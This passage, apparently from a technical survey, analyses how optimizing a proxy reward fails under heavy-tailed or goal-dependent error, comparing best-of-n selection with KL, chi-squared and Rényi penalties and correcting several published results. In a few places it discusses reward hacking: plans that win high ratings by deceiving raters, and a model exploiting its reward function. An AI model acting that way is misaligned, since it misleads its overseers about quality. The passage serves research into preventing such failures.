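At a rating of 2, the t-distributed error looks slightly better than the Laplace error. Nobody could tell from ratings that low which type of error would make higher ratings lose their value as evidence.

These results describe limits, but a developer always stops at some finite amount of selection. Gui and colleagues also show that expected quality never falls as the rating rises, whatever the distribution of V, if the error's density p is log-concave, meaning that log p never bends upwards. Normal and Laplace errors meet this condition. If an error doesn't, expected quality falls at some point as the rating rises for at least one goal V that takes only two values.

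An error can meet the tail condition of Theorem 6 and still fail to be log-concave. Take the same good and bad plans, and suppose that 99% of ratings have a normal error with a standard deviation of 1, while the other 1%, given by careless raters, have a normal error with a standard deviation of 10. Both kinds of error have very thin tails. A plan rated 3 has a 92% chance of being good, but a plan rated 6 has only a 51% chance, because almost every 6 comes from a careless rater. The probability eventually rises again, as the theory implies, but it does not pass 92% until the rating reaches about 243. The chance of a rating that high is far below 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, so no practical amount of sampling would produce one.

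For practical purposes, this error behaves like a heavy-tailed one. A sample of 10 plans would usually contain none with a careless rating, but best-of-1,000 would nearly always select one. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that best-of-n depends mainly on the top 1/n of scores, so a defect confined to a small fraction δ of scores has almost no effect until n is around 1/δ.

The same thing can hide a truly heavy tail. With t-distributed error, the gain from selection eventually shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/ν), where ν is the degrees of freedom. At n = 512, that factor is about 0.08 for ν = 2.5 but still 0.81 for ν = 30. Gui and colleagues ran simulations up to n = 512 with a uniformly distributed goal and six correlations between proxy and goal. The average goal value began to fall at all six correlations when ν was 2.5, 3, 4 or 6, but was still rising at n = 512 when ν was 30. All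 of these t-distributed errors have heavy tails, and with each of them the average goal value returns to its original level in the limit. Normal error gave no downturn, and Laplace error gave a plateau, as predicted.

### Weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law

El-Mhamdi and Hoang look at correlation instead of expected quality. They keep the top fraction α of outcomes by score and calculate the correlation between U and V among those. In a weak Goodhart's law, this correlation goes to zero as α shrinks, and in a strong one it becomes negative. (Majka and El-Mhamdi later gave "weak" and "strong" different meanings, based on the value the goal ends up with.)

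Selection can still raise quality when the correlation between rating and quality is near zero. If quality and error are both standard normal, their theorem gives a very weak law, in which the correlation fades extremely slowly. It is 0.71 among all plans, 0.30 among the top 1% and 0.19 among the top millionth, while expected quality rises from 1.9 in the top 1% to 3.5 in the top millionth. The correlation fades because the ratings of the surviving plans get closer together while their qualities remain about as spread out as before.

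If the goal is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the correlation becomes exactly zero once the threshold is high enough, and the expected goal stays constant. With power-law error, the correlation turns negative. Suppose the density of the error falls like x⁻ᵝ. An error that exceeds some large value x exceeds it by x/(β − 2) on average, so the average excess grows with x. If β = 4 and the threshold is 10, a plan of quality 0 needs an error of at least 10 to pass, and its average score when it passes is 15. A plan of quality 1 needs an error of only 9, and its average is 14.5. Because the worse plan has the higher average, raising the threshold removes good plans faster than bad ones. Expected quality falls back towards 0.5, and the correlation returns to zero from below.

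When the goal also follows a power law, with a density that falls like v⁻ᵞ, the correlation among the top outcomes approaches 1 if γ is smaller than β, because the goal then has the heavier tail. If γ is larger, El-Mhamdi and Hoang state that the correlation is negative. But their formula for γ − β between 0 and 2 includes a constant that they describe as positive, which is true only if γ exceeds β by more than 1. With γ = 4 and β = 3.5, the constant is negative, so the correlation is positive. With this correction, their result agrees with Theorem 5, in which gains in the goal disappear only if the exponents differ by more than 1.

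They could not prove a result for lognormal error with a uniform goal. Their numerical calculations suggested that the goal might rise, fall and then rise again to a higher level, but they warn that these calculations may be unreliable. Even if the second rise is real, it can't last, because lognormal error belongs to the class for which the expected goal returns to its original mean.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also use their analysis to suggest how selective to be. Let ρ be the correlation between U and V among all outcomes, and let ε = √(1/ρ² − 1), which is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the goal. They suggest that keeping a share α smaller than about ε can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, this means keeping at least the top 49%, and with a correlation of 0.99, at least the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

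These limits come from the case of power-law error and a uniform goal. They don't apply to normal error, where expected quality keeps rising as selection gets harder. Even if the selected outcomes must show a healthy correlation, the rough limit for two normal variables is α > exp(−1/(2ε²)), or about 1 in 50 billion for a correlation of 0.99. The limits also don't hold for every power-law error. In one calculation with ε = 1/256 and a power-law goal whose tail was thinner than the error's, the strong law appeared only when selection reached about 1 in 4 million.

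Even for a uniform goal, the figures are only orders of magnitude, because the derivation sets the variance of the goal to 1 when the variance of a uniform variable between 0 and 1 is 1/12. One can redo the calculation for power-law errors that are usually small compared with the range of V. Near the best level of selection, the average quality of the plans kept falls short of the maximum by about

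α/2 + Var(X)/(2α).

The first term is the loss from keeping too many plans, and the second is the loss from selecting for error. Their sum is smallest when α equals the standard deviation of X, which is ε/√12. The limits then become roughly 14%, 4% and 0.3%, which are less severe than the published 49%, 14% and 1%. Even so, choosing the top 1% would still not be justified at a correlation of 0.99 if the error followed a power law.

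### Why independent error can't make things worse than at the start

If X is independent of V, conditioning on a high score never brings the expected goal below its original mean, however heavy the tail of X, because better plans need less error to pass. Let g(v) = P(X ≥ t − v) be the probability that a plan of quality v passes the threshold t. The error has the same distribution for every plan, so g(v) never decreases as v rises.

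The expected quality of the plans that pass is E[V·g(V)]/E[g(V)]. Now draw two plans at random, with qualities V and V′. The better of the two also has the higher or equal chance of passing, so

(V − V′)(g(V) − g(V′)) ≥ 0.

The average of the left-hand side is 2(E[V·g(V)] − E[V]·E[g(V)]), so this expression can't be negative either. Dividing by E[g(V)] gives E[V | U ≥ t] ≥ E[V].

The argument works for any selection method, including best-of-n, where a higher rating never lowers a plan's chance of being kept. It doesn't work if we look only at plans with one exact rating. If many errors are close to 10 and few are close to 9, a plan rated exactly 10 is more likely to have a quality of 0 than 1.

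In this model, then, heavy-tailed error can at worst cancel the benefit of selection. That might still be a serious loss if someone was relying on the benefit, for instance because the base model's average output is poor or unsafe. But the informal worry is about outcomes that are bad *because* someone optimized for the score, such as a plan that gets a high rating by deceiving its raters and is worse than an ordinary plan. If a stronger search finds more such plans, large errors and low quality occur together, and X is no longer independent of V. The model assumes independence, so the lower bound is no evidence that this kind of harm won't happen.

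## Does a penalty for straying from the base model limit the damage?

Developers who train on human feedback usually rely on a KL penalty for moving away from the base model, rather than a rating threshold. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail if the proxy's scores are heavy-tailed under the base model. Some policies then earn an arbitrarily high expected score with almost no penalty, however high developers set β, the penalty's weight.

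### A very high expected score for almost no divergence

Suppose that a plan from the base model gets a rating above t with probability t⁻³, for every t above 1. One plan in 10¹⁸ then gets more than a million. Now adjust the model so that it writes such plans once in 10,000 times, and make all other plans very slightly less likely to compensate. The expected rating rises by at least 10⁻⁴ × 10⁶ = 100. (The exact figure is about 150, because plans rated above a million have an average rating of 1.5 million.) The divergence is

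10⁻⁴·log(10⁻⁴/10⁻¹⁸) + (1 − 10⁻⁴)·log(1 − 10⁻⁴) ≈ 0.003 nats.

For comparison, choosing the better of two plans has a divergence of 0.19 nats, about 60 times as much.

The penalty is so small because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the change in probability. Each of the highly rated plans becomes 10¹⁴ times as likely, but the logarithm of 10¹⁴ is only 32, and it is multiplied by the plans' new probability, one in 10,000. Raising the penalty's weight β doesn't solve the problem. With β = 10,000, the penalty is about 31 points, which is still less than the gain. If the model instead writes plans rated above 10¹² once in a million times, its expected rating rises by at least a million, with a KL divergence of only 0.00007 nats.

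The same is possible with any heavy-tailed distribution that has a finite mean (Theorem 1). The proof raises the probability of exceeding t to c/t, which adds roughly c or more to the mean. The divergence is at most about (c/t)·log[1/P(U > t)]. With a heavy tail, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches 0 as t grows. If the tail fell like e^(−t), the divergence would approach c instead, and with a normal tail it would grow without limit.

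The penalty applies to a language model's distribution of texts, so Theorem 3 extends the result from ratings to texts. Because the rating depends only on the finished text, Kwa and colleagues can multiply each text's probability by a factor that depends only on its rating. Texts with the same rating keep their relative probabilities, so the divergence between the original and new distributions of texts is no larger than the divergence between the corresponding distributions of ratings. A model can then reproduce the new distribution by choosing each next token (a word or piece of a word) with the right probability. The theorem doesn't cover the possibility that a real network might be unable to represent those probabilities exactly.

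The effect on true quality depends on the tails of V. According to Theorem 2, if V is light-tailed, a limit on the divergence also limits the expected V, and any gain in V disappears as the divergence shrinks to 0. If quality is normal with standard deviation σ, a divergence of d nats can raise its mean by at most σ√(2d), so the 0.003 nats in the example allow a rise of only 0.08 standard deviations.

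Corollary 1 combines these results. If V is light-tailed and error makes the proxy heavy-tailed, there are policies whose expected proxy score goes to infinity while their divergence goes to 0 and their expected V approaches a value no higher than the base model's. This is another case of catastrophic Goodhart. None of these results requires error to be independent of the goal.

The corollary is worded "no higher" because the definition of a light tail concerns only very high values. If very low values of V are also rare enough, the same argument rules out a large fall. If they aren't, a policy with almost no divergence from the base model can have an arbitrarily low expected V, for instance by occasionally writing plans with an enormous rating and an equally enormous negative quality. According to a reply in the comments on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum version of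 the paper, "it could be anything" if V has a heavy upper tail as well, because KL divergence barely restricts the mean of a heavy-tailed quantity.

### Would training find such a policy?

These theorems show that such policies exist, but they don't show that training finds them. In the example, the base model would have to write about 10¹⁸ plans to produce one rated above a million. Training that learns only from sampled outputs would have to reach such plans gradually, through more common, lower-rated ones.

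According to *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, such a policy would be difficult to tell from the base model by its outputs alone, because the two behave alike most of the time. The essay originally said "impossible", but a commenter objected that training must have sampled some of the extreme outputs, and that developers could easily catch outliers large enough to change the model. The exception would be a model that worked out how its reward function works and exploited it without having done so in training. A reply to the comment accepted the criticism but expressed continued concern about future training methods that optimize better and that people can't inspect for outliers.

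Kwa and colleagues think maximizing E[U] − β·KL is less likely to cause catastrophic Goodhart than to send both the expected score and the divergence to infinity, in which case V might grow too. But they do expect catastrophic Goodhart in some other setups, such as when a developer passes the expected score E[U] through a function that never exceeds 1 and then subtracts the KL penalty. Once the expected score is high enough, a policy can do better only by reducing the divergence, so the best policies are near-copies of the base model that occasionally make a huge error.

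They also think it likely when developers hold the divergence at a fixed target, which they often do by adjusting β during training. The model can use that divergence to improve quality or to produce rare, huge errors. Suppose the target is 1 nat, quality is standard normal, and error is independent of quality and has the t⁻³ tail. Using all the divergence to improve quality raises V, and therefore U, by 1.4 points. Using it all to produce errors above a million lets the model produce such an error in about one of every 37 outputs, which raises U by at least 27,000 points. If the model divides the divergence between the two to maximize U, V rises by less than 0.0001.

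### When the penalty works

If some policy maximizes E[U] − β·KL, it is an exponential tilt of the base model:

π*(y) = π₀(y)·e^(U(y)/β)/Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 1, each extra point of rating multiplies a plan's relative probability by e, or about 2.7.

Because U = V + X, the factor e^(U/β) is the product of e^(V/β) and e^(X/β). If V and X are independent under the base model, the first factor changes only the distribution of V, and the second changes only that of X. V therefore ends up with the same distribution as if the developers had trained on true quality with the same β. The change in X still adds to the divergence from the base model. For example, if V and X are both standard normal and β = 0.5, the mean of each rises from 0 to 2, and the total divergence is 4 nats. Training on V alone would also raise its mean to 2, but with a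 divergence of only 2 nats.

This explains Theorem 4, under which the expected V of the optimal policy goes to infinity as β goes to 0 if V and X are light-tailed, V has no upper limit and U has a continuous distribution. Kwa and colleagues don't include independence in the theorem's statement, but they say in their discussion that the result needs it.

Here too, "light-tailed" must have its stricter meaning. The tilt exists only if Z is finite, which under independence requires E[e^(V/β)] and E[e^(X/β)] to be finite. A smaller β makes this condition harder to meet. Normal errors meet it for every β, but exponential errors with P(X > x) = e^(−x) meet it only if β is above 1. If V is standard normal and the errors are exponential, then as β falls towards 1, the mean of V rises towards 1, the same plateau as under conditioning, while the expected error goes to infinity. When β is 1 or less,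 there is no optimal policy, because rare errors can raise the objective without limit. With heavy-tailed error, Z is infinite for every β, so there is never an optimal policy.

### Limiting the largest changes

*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* suggests two remedies. One is to limit how many times more likely any output can become. With a limit of 100, plans rated above a million could rise from one in 10¹⁸ to at most one in 10¹⁶, too few to noticeably affect the average. Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor developed in 2016, have such a limit. So does best-of-n, which can't make any output more than n times as likely as before.

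The other remedy is to bound the score of each output. Capping only the average score leaves huge individual errors worthwhile. But bounding scores can introduce its own error. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a stock-trading system that earns a bounded reward for profit has no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

Developers can also keep a penalty but use a divergence that rises faster as outputs become more likely. The chi-squared divergence is

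χ²(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y)·[π(y)/π₀(y) − 1],

which depends on the ratio of the two probabilities instead of its logarithm. The Rényi divergence is a family of measures with an order α above 1:

D_α(π‖π₀) = [1/(α − 1)]·log Σ π(y)·[π(y)/π₀(y)]^(α−1).

It approaches KL divergence as α approaches 1, and for α = 2 it equals log(1 + χ²). The table shows how much these measures differ for the same change.

| Change to the base model | KL | Chi-squared | Rényi, order 2 |
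|---|---|---|---|
| Normally distributed scores rise by one standard deviation | 0.5 | 1.7 | 1 |
| Outputs with a probability of 1 in 10¹⁸ appear once in 10,000 times | 0.003 | 10¹⁰ | 23 |
| An output with a probability of 1 in a million appears half the time | 6.2 | 250,000 | 12.4 |

### What the chi-squared penalty guarantees

*Correlated Proxies* contains a theorem that ties the chi-squared divergence to the goal itself. Let r be the correlation between U and V under the base model, which must be positive, and let σ_U and σ_V be their standard deviations there. If a policy π changes the expected proxy by ΔU and the expected goal by ΔV, then

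ΔV/σ_V ≥ (1/r)·[ΔU/σ_U − √((1 − r²)·χ²(π‖π₀))].

The bound holds because a policy can shift the mean of any quantity by at most √χ² times that quantity's standard deviation under the base model. The proxy is the sum of a part proportional to V and a remainder uncorrelated with V. The remainder can account for only a limited rise in the proxy, so any further rise must come from V. The theorem requires finite standard deviations, but not light tails or independence.

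The same fact explains why a policy can no longer use rare, huge errors to raise its average rating a lot while keeping the divergence small. Ratings with the t⁻³ tail have a standard deviation of about 0.87, so any policy that raises the average rating by 100 has a chi-squared divergence of at least 13,000.

Suppose r = 0.9, the chi-squared divergence is 1, and the average rating has risen by 0.8 standard deviations. Average quality must then have risen by at least 0.4 standard deviations. If r is only 0.5, the lower bound is −0.13, so quality may have fallen.

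A policy that maximizes the right-hand side can't have a lower expected V than the base model, because leaving the model unchanged gives a bound of 0. But the maximum may be 0, so the theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement. Using it to confirm one also requires an estimate of r, which requires some measurement of true quality on the base model's outputs.

*Correlated Proxies* also argues for comparing the situations that two policies lead to, as well as their individual decisions. In one simulation, a system gives insulin to patients with diabetes, and the proxy prioritizes reducing the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy in every decision, yet the patients' glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range. The paper's penalty therefore applies to the distribution of states and actions over a whole run. For a chatbot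 that gives a single answer, this is equivalent to comparing individual decisions.

In the glucose simulation, this change mattered far more than the choice of divergence. The table gives median true rewards over five runs, and higher is better. Glucose rewards are in thousands, and the language-model test uses a larger reward model as a stand-in for the goal.

| Training method | Glucose simulation | Language model |
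|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no optimization | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on decisions | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on decisions | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL penalty on states and actions | −48.9 | Same as on decisions |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −47.6 | Same as on decisions |

For the language model, chi-squared outperformed KL by 0.13, which is less than the standard deviation of the KL runs, 0.27. These figures also use the penalty strength that gave each method the highest true reward, which a developer normally can't observe. Chi-squared penalties did tend to work over a wider range of strengths, which matters when the best strength is unknown. These experiments didn't vary the tails of the proxy, so they don't measure how much chi-squared helps against heavy-tailed error in particular.

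### Rényi penalties under heavy tails

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, addressed heavy tails directly. They assume that the probability of a score at least t away from its mean is at most 2·exp(−(t/K)^θ), for some constant K. A θ of 2 allows tails like those of a normal distribution, a θ of 1 allows exponential tails, and a θ below 1 allows heavy ones. Their theorem says that any policy raises the expected proxy score by at most

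C·(2^(1/θ)·[D_α(π‖π₀) + c]^(1/θ) + 2),

where C reflects the scale of the scores and c depends only on α and θ. A fixed Rényi divergence therefore allows only a finite rise in the proxy, unlike a fixed KL divergence. The heavier the tail, the looser the limit: with θ = 0.5, it grows with the square of the divergence.

Power laws have tails too heavy for this theorem, so it doesn't cover the t⁻³ example. Hölder's inequality still gives a finite limit in that example for a penalty of any order α above 1.5. For a tail that falls like t⁻¹·⁵, the order would have to be above 3, so a chi-squared penalty, which corresponds to order 2, wouldn't be enough.

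The optimal policy also changes. It multiplies the base model's probability for each output by a weight, which grows exponentially with the output's score under a KL penalty. With a limit on the Rényi divergence of order 2, the weight is usually proportional to how far the score exceeds some threshold, and is zero below that threshold. An output 20 points above the threshold then gets twice the weight of one 10 points above it. With a KL penalty and β = 1, it would get about 22,000 times the weight.

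For best-of-n, the Rényi divergence is at most log n, so for large n the expected proxy score rises at most in proportion to (log n)^(1/θ). If θ is 0.5, going from 100 to 10,000 samples roughly quadruples this bound.

Zhang and colleagues tested the penalty on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. A small reward model served as the proxy, and a stronger one, the gold reward model, stood in for the goal. Because common reward models often look light-tailed, they made the proxy heavy-tailed by raising the size of each score to the power of 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign. With a power of 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. They then trained with a KL penalty and with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, and checked the results on 128 prompts held out of training.

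With the KL penalty, the proxy score generally kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then collapsed. With the Rényi penalties, the gold score typically rose and then levelled off. This fits the theory, but the Rényi runs also had a stronger penalty. All runs used β = 1, and for any given policy the Rényi divergence is at least as large as the KL divergence and never falls as the order rises. A KL penalty with a larger β might therefore have prevented some of the collapse.

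The transformation also keeps the answers in the same order by score, so best-of-n would choose the same answers with or without it. Whether this kind of heavy tail does harm depends on whether the training method uses the size of the scores or only their order.

In another test, the researchers added heavy-tailed random noise to the proxy. The gold score again rose and levelled off, but the reported runs cover only Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, so there is no KL run for comparison. In a further experiment, they left the scores unaltered and trained a policy to find token sequences that a reward model greatly overrates. The resulting scores had a heavier upper tail with a KL penalty than with Rényi penalties. Scores from a separate reward model eventually fell under the KL penalty but levelled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4.

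The Rényi theorem bounds only the proxy, U, and a model identical to the base model satisfies the bound without any gain in the goal, V. The penalty applies to good outputs as well as bad ones. If the base model writes an excellent plan once in a million attempts, training it to write that plan half the time produces a KL divergence of 6.2 nats but a chi-squared divergence of 250,000. A strong chi-squared penalty would therefore prevent the model from learning to write the plan reliably, even if the plan's high rating were entirely deserved.

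## What changes when the error depends on the goal?

When error is independent of quality, selection can't bring average quality below its starting level, because better plans are at least as likely to pass the threshold as worse ones. If the error's distribution changes with quality, worse plans can be more likely to pass, and selection then lowers average quality. In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, selection already caused a loss with bounded error, but the proxy left out part of the goal. Selection can also lower average quality when ratings are right on average at every level of quality and only their spread varies.

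### Noise that affects only some plans

Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in a footnote. Quality V is standard normal. Plans with a quality between −1 and 1 get a rating with normal error, with mean 0 and variance 4. Every other plan gets a rating equal to its quality. The error is light-tailed and unbiased at every level of quality. If the same error affected all plans, the expected quality of the selected plans would grow without limit as t rises. When it affects only plans between −1 and 1, the footnote gives a limit of 0, which is no better than random choice.

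The limit is actually 1. A plan outside the band passes a high threshold only if its quality is at least t, and the probability of that falls roughly like exp(−t²/2). A plan inside the band needs an error of at least t − v, which has a probability of roughly

exp(−(t − v)²/8) = exp(−t²/8) · exp(tv/4) · exp(−v²/8).

The first factor is far larger than exp(−t²/2), so almost every plan that passes comes from the band. This factor is the same for every plan in the band, and the third factor doesn't depend on t. The second factor favours better plans more strongly as t rises, so the plans that pass become concentrated near the upper end of the band, where V = 1.

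| Threshold | Average quality if only the band is noisy | Average quality if all plans are equally noisy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 20 |

The footnote's main point still holds after the correction, because average quality no longer grows without limit. Rating the best plans more accurately makes hard selection much less useful here, because a plan of quality 5 always gets a rating of 5 and can't pass a threshold of 10, while an ordinary plan occasionally passes by luck.

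The result gets worse if the noisy band covers qualities from −2 to −1 instead. The same argument then gives a limit of −1, which is below the average of all plans. The ratings still look good overall, with a correlation of 0.80 with quality. But the average quality of the selected plans falls from 1.57 at a threshold of 2 to 0.53 at 3, −0.97 at 4 and −1.26 at 5. About 1 plan in 1,800 passes the threshold of 4, so a developer who generated a few dozen plans would be wise to trust the ratings, while one who generated several thousand would usually end up with a plan from the noisy band.

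### A light-tailed error that does unlimited harm

In both versions of the footnote's example, the edge of the band limits the damage. The next example, which is original here, has no such limit. Suppose that raters judge average and good plans with a fixed amount of noise, but find bad plans confusing, so that their ratings scatter more widely the worse a plan is:

X = (1 + max(0, −V))·Z,

where V and Z are independent standard normal variables. The error has a standard deviation of 1 for a plan of quality 2 and of 4 for a plan of quality −3. It averages zero at every level of quality. Its variance over all plans is about 2.30, which gives a correlation between rating and quality of 1/√3.30, or about 0.55. Its tail falls roughly like e^(−x), so it is light.

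A plan can reach a very high rating t in two ways. In the first, positive quality contributes to the rating. The most probable split is then V = Z = t/2, as with any two identically distributed normal variables, and its probability density is proportional to exp(−t²/4).

In the second, quality is very low. If V = −w, where w is large but much smaller than t, the plan needs a Z of about t/w. The density is then proportional to

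exp(−w²/2 − t²/(2w²)).

A larger w makes the plan rarer but reduces the luck it needs. The two terms balance when w² = t, and the density is then roughly e^(−t). Once t is well above 4, this is much larger than exp(−t²/4). At t = 100, the two values are roughly e^(−100) and e^(−2500). Nearly all plans with very high ratings are therefore terrible, with a quality of around −√t.

| Threshold | Share of plans that pass | Average quality of those plans |
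|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 3 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 1 in 10 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 1 in 39 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 1 in 190 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 1 in 860 | −1.0 |
| 10 | 1 in 220,000 | −2.7 |
| 100 | About 1 in 10⁴⁵ | −9.5 |

Replacing the borderline tail of X with one thinner than exponential, as Theorem 6 of Kwa and colleagues requires, doesn't prevent the harm. If √max(0, −V) replaces max(0, −V) in the formula, the tail of X falls faster than every exponential, but average quality still falls without limit, roughly in proportion to −t^(2/3).

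A KL penalty doesn't prevent it either. In the original example, the policy that maximizes E[U] − β·KL has an average quality of 0.35 when β is 1.5, compared with 0 for the base model. Relaxing the penalty slightly can turn this modest gain into a large loss. The average is −0.13 at β = 1.1 and −3.5 at β = 1.01, and it goes to minus infinity as β falls towards 1. No optimal policy exists when β is below 1.

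### Why the spread of the error outweighs quality

Gui and colleagues proved a general result of this kind, which they call "scale beats shift". In their model, quality has a minimum and a maximum. For a plan of quality v, the error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ(v), which varies continuously with v and is positive for almost all plans. If σ(v) is largest at a single value of v that occurs among the plans, the expected quality of a plan with rating t approaches that value as t grows. The expected quality under best-of-n also approaches that value as n grows.

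The proof compares how well different qualities explain the same rating. Apart from terms that don't grow with t, the log-probability of a rating t for a plan of quality v is

−t²/(2σ(v)²) + tv/σ(v)².

The first term grows with the square of the rating t and otherwise depends only on the spread of the error. Only the second term, which grows in proportion to t, depends on quality. If the spread is the same for all plans, the first term doesn't distinguish between them, and the second favours the best. Any difference in spread makes the first term outweigh the second once t is large enough.

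Suppose half of all plans are good (V = 1) and half are bad (V = 0), and the error has a standard deviation of 1 for good plans and 1.3 for bad ones. A plan rated 2.5 has a 73% chance of being good, but the chance falls to 62% at a rating of 4, 42% at 5, and about 0.5% at 8. The errors have tails as thin as a normal distribution's, so they meet the strictest tail condition in any of the theorems on independent error.

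The error's spread can vary because the error is proportional to quality, as in U = V(1 + ε) with a normal ε. Ratings are then least reliable for plans with a large effect, good or bad. When the worst possible plan does more harm than the best one does good, best-of-n converges on the worst plan. For example, if quality ranges from −2 to 1, the quality of the selected plan converges to −2.

Gui and colleagues tested the prediction by simulation, with quality uniform between −1.73 and 1.73 and six levels of correlation between proxy and goal. When the spread of the error increased with quality, best-of-n did best at the largest n tested, 512, at all six levels. When the spread decreased with quality, the average goal value peaked at a smaller n and then clearly fell at four of the six levels. The largest fall was 1.94, which left the result worse than random choice. One of the declines occurred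 with a proxy whose rank accuracy, a measure of how well it orders outputs by quality, was 0.828, so the goal value can decline at large n even when the proxy ranks outputs fairly well on average.

When outputs are simply right or wrong, the outcome depends only on the ratio of a score's probability density among right answers to its density among wrong ones. If this ratio grows without limit at high scores, an answer with a very high score is almost certainly right. If it approaches 1, a very high score gives no information about whether the answer is right, and if it approaches 0, the answer is almost certainly wrong. When the error is independent of whether the answer is right, the two score distributions must have the same shape, one shifted relative to the other, which limits how the ratio can behave. Without independence, the group of answers with the heavier tail dominates at very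 high scores. If the tails have the same shape, the group with the wider spread dominates, and quality matters only when the spreads are also equal.

### When does best-of-n start to favour wrong answers?

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If scores are normally distributed for both kinds of answer, which kind tends to win depends on the means when n is small and on the spreads when n is large.

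| Higher average score | Wider spread | Accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Right answers | Rises towards 100% |
| Wrong answers | Right answers | Falls at first, then rises towards 100% |
| Right answers | Wrong answers | Rises at first, then falls towards 0 |
| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | Falls towards 0 |

The third case is the most dangerous, because a developer who tests small values of n sees accuracy improve. To estimate where the change comes, Yano and colleagues use the fact that the highest of n normal draws lies roughly σ√(2 log n) above the mean. Write μc and σc for the mean and standard deviation of the scores of correct answers, and μw and σw for those of wrong ones. The two maxima are about equal when

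μc + σc√(2 log n) = μw + σw√(2 log n),

and solving for n gives

n* = exp((μc − μw)²/(2(σw − σc)²)).

This number is extremely sensitive to the difference in spread. Suppose right answers score 1 point higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, n* is about 7. At 1.3 it is about 260, at 1.2 about 270,000, and at 1.1 about 5 × 10²¹. A small error in estimating the spreads can therefore make a problem that would appear within a few hundred samples look like one that would take more samples than any developer would ever draw, or the reverse.

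Yano and colleagues describe n* as a rough scale for the crossover, not as the n with the highest accuracy. The two agreed well in their simulations but can be far apart. If half of all answers are right and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.3, accuracy peaks at about 71% near n = 15. At n = 259, where the formula puts the crossover, accuracy is still about 64%. It returns to 50%, the level of random choice, at around n = 3,000. The formula also ignores how common right answers are, which affects how high the best right answer is likely to score.

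The same authors examined how six reward models scored answers to mathematics and programming problems, with 10,000 answers per problem. Right answers had higher average scores, and wrong answers often had a larger variance. They treat this as possible evidence that best-of-n often becomes harmful in practice. But variance measures spread in both directions, and only the upper tails of the two distributions determine which kind of answer best-of-n selects at large n. Wrong answers could have a larger variance because some of them get very low scores, and best-of-n never selects those.

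### Infinite harm with the same variance everywhere

El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already shown that a proxy can be infinitely harmful when its error depends on the goal. In their example, only the thickness of the error's tail changes with quality. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, so checking the average and variance would not reveal the problem.

The best possible plan in this example has a quality of 0, and worse ones become exponentially rarer, with a density of e^v for v ≤ 0. For a plan of quality v, the upper tail of the error follows a power law whose density falls like x^(−β), with

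β = 4 + 1/(1 − v).

β is 5 for the best plans and falls toward 4 as plans get worse, so the error has the thickest tails for the worst plans. A negative error of fixed size, occurring with some probability, brings the average error back to zero. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the expected quality of the selected plans goes to minus infinity as the threshold rises.

A comparison of exponents also shows how quickly this happens. A plan of quality −w passes a threshold t with a probability roughly proportional to t^(−3 − 1/(1 + w)), and its own density is e^(−w). The most probable w therefore minimizes

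w + (log t)/(1 + w),

which happens when (1 + w)² = log t. Quality falls only about as fast as −√(log t). An average of −10 would take a threshold of around 10⁵².

As the threshold rises, the earlier light-tailed example does harm far sooner than this one, which has power-law error. But power-law error also produces high ratings far more often, so comparing the two by the share α of plans that pass is fairer. Quality falls roughly as −√(log(1/α)) in the light-tailed example and roughly as −√(log(1/α)/3) in this one. Unlimited harm therefore doesn't require heavy tails, and in this comparison heavy tails don't cause faster harm. In both examples, the worst plans are the most likely to receive an enormous overestimate.

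### The claim that dependence does not matter for light tails

Majka and El-Mhamdi seem to reach the opposite conclusion. According to their abstract, if goal and error are both light-tailed, dependence between them does not change the kind of Goodhart effect that occurs. In their summary of results, they classify all such cases as benign, meaning that the goal still approaches its maximum.

The theorem behind this claim covers only goals and errors that are jointly normal. Let a be the variance of V, b the variance of X, and c their covariance, with both means at 0. As t grows,

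E[V | U > t] ≈ t·(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

The theorem assumes that a is greater than b. A covariance can't exceed √(ab) in size, which is then less than a, so a + c, the covariance between the proxy and the goal, must be positive. The assumption therefore guarantees that the proxy and the goal are positively correlated. Under joint normality, the expected goal is a linear function of the proxy, so the positive relationship among ordinary outputs continues with the same slope at every higher score.

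Joint normality also restricts how the error can depend on the goal. Given V = v, the error has mean cv/a and variance b − c²/a, so its mean can change with v while its variance stays the same. This excludes the kind of dependence that causes the problem in the footnote, in the example of confusing plans and in "scale beats shift". In all three, the goal and the error both have light tails, and only the joint distribution isn't normal. The claim is therefore false for light tails in general.

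Under the theorem's conditions, a negative covariance, meaning that raters tend to underrate good plans, makes selection more effective, because a plan has to be very good to get a high rating despite the raters' bias. If a = 1, b = 0.25 and c = −0.3, each extra point of rating corresponds to about 1.08 points of quality at high thresholds. Without the condition on the variances, a strong enough negative covariance reverses the slope. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of rating corresponds to a loss of a quarter of a point of quality. A developer could easily notice such a proxy, though, because it correlates negatively with the goal even before anyone optimizes it.

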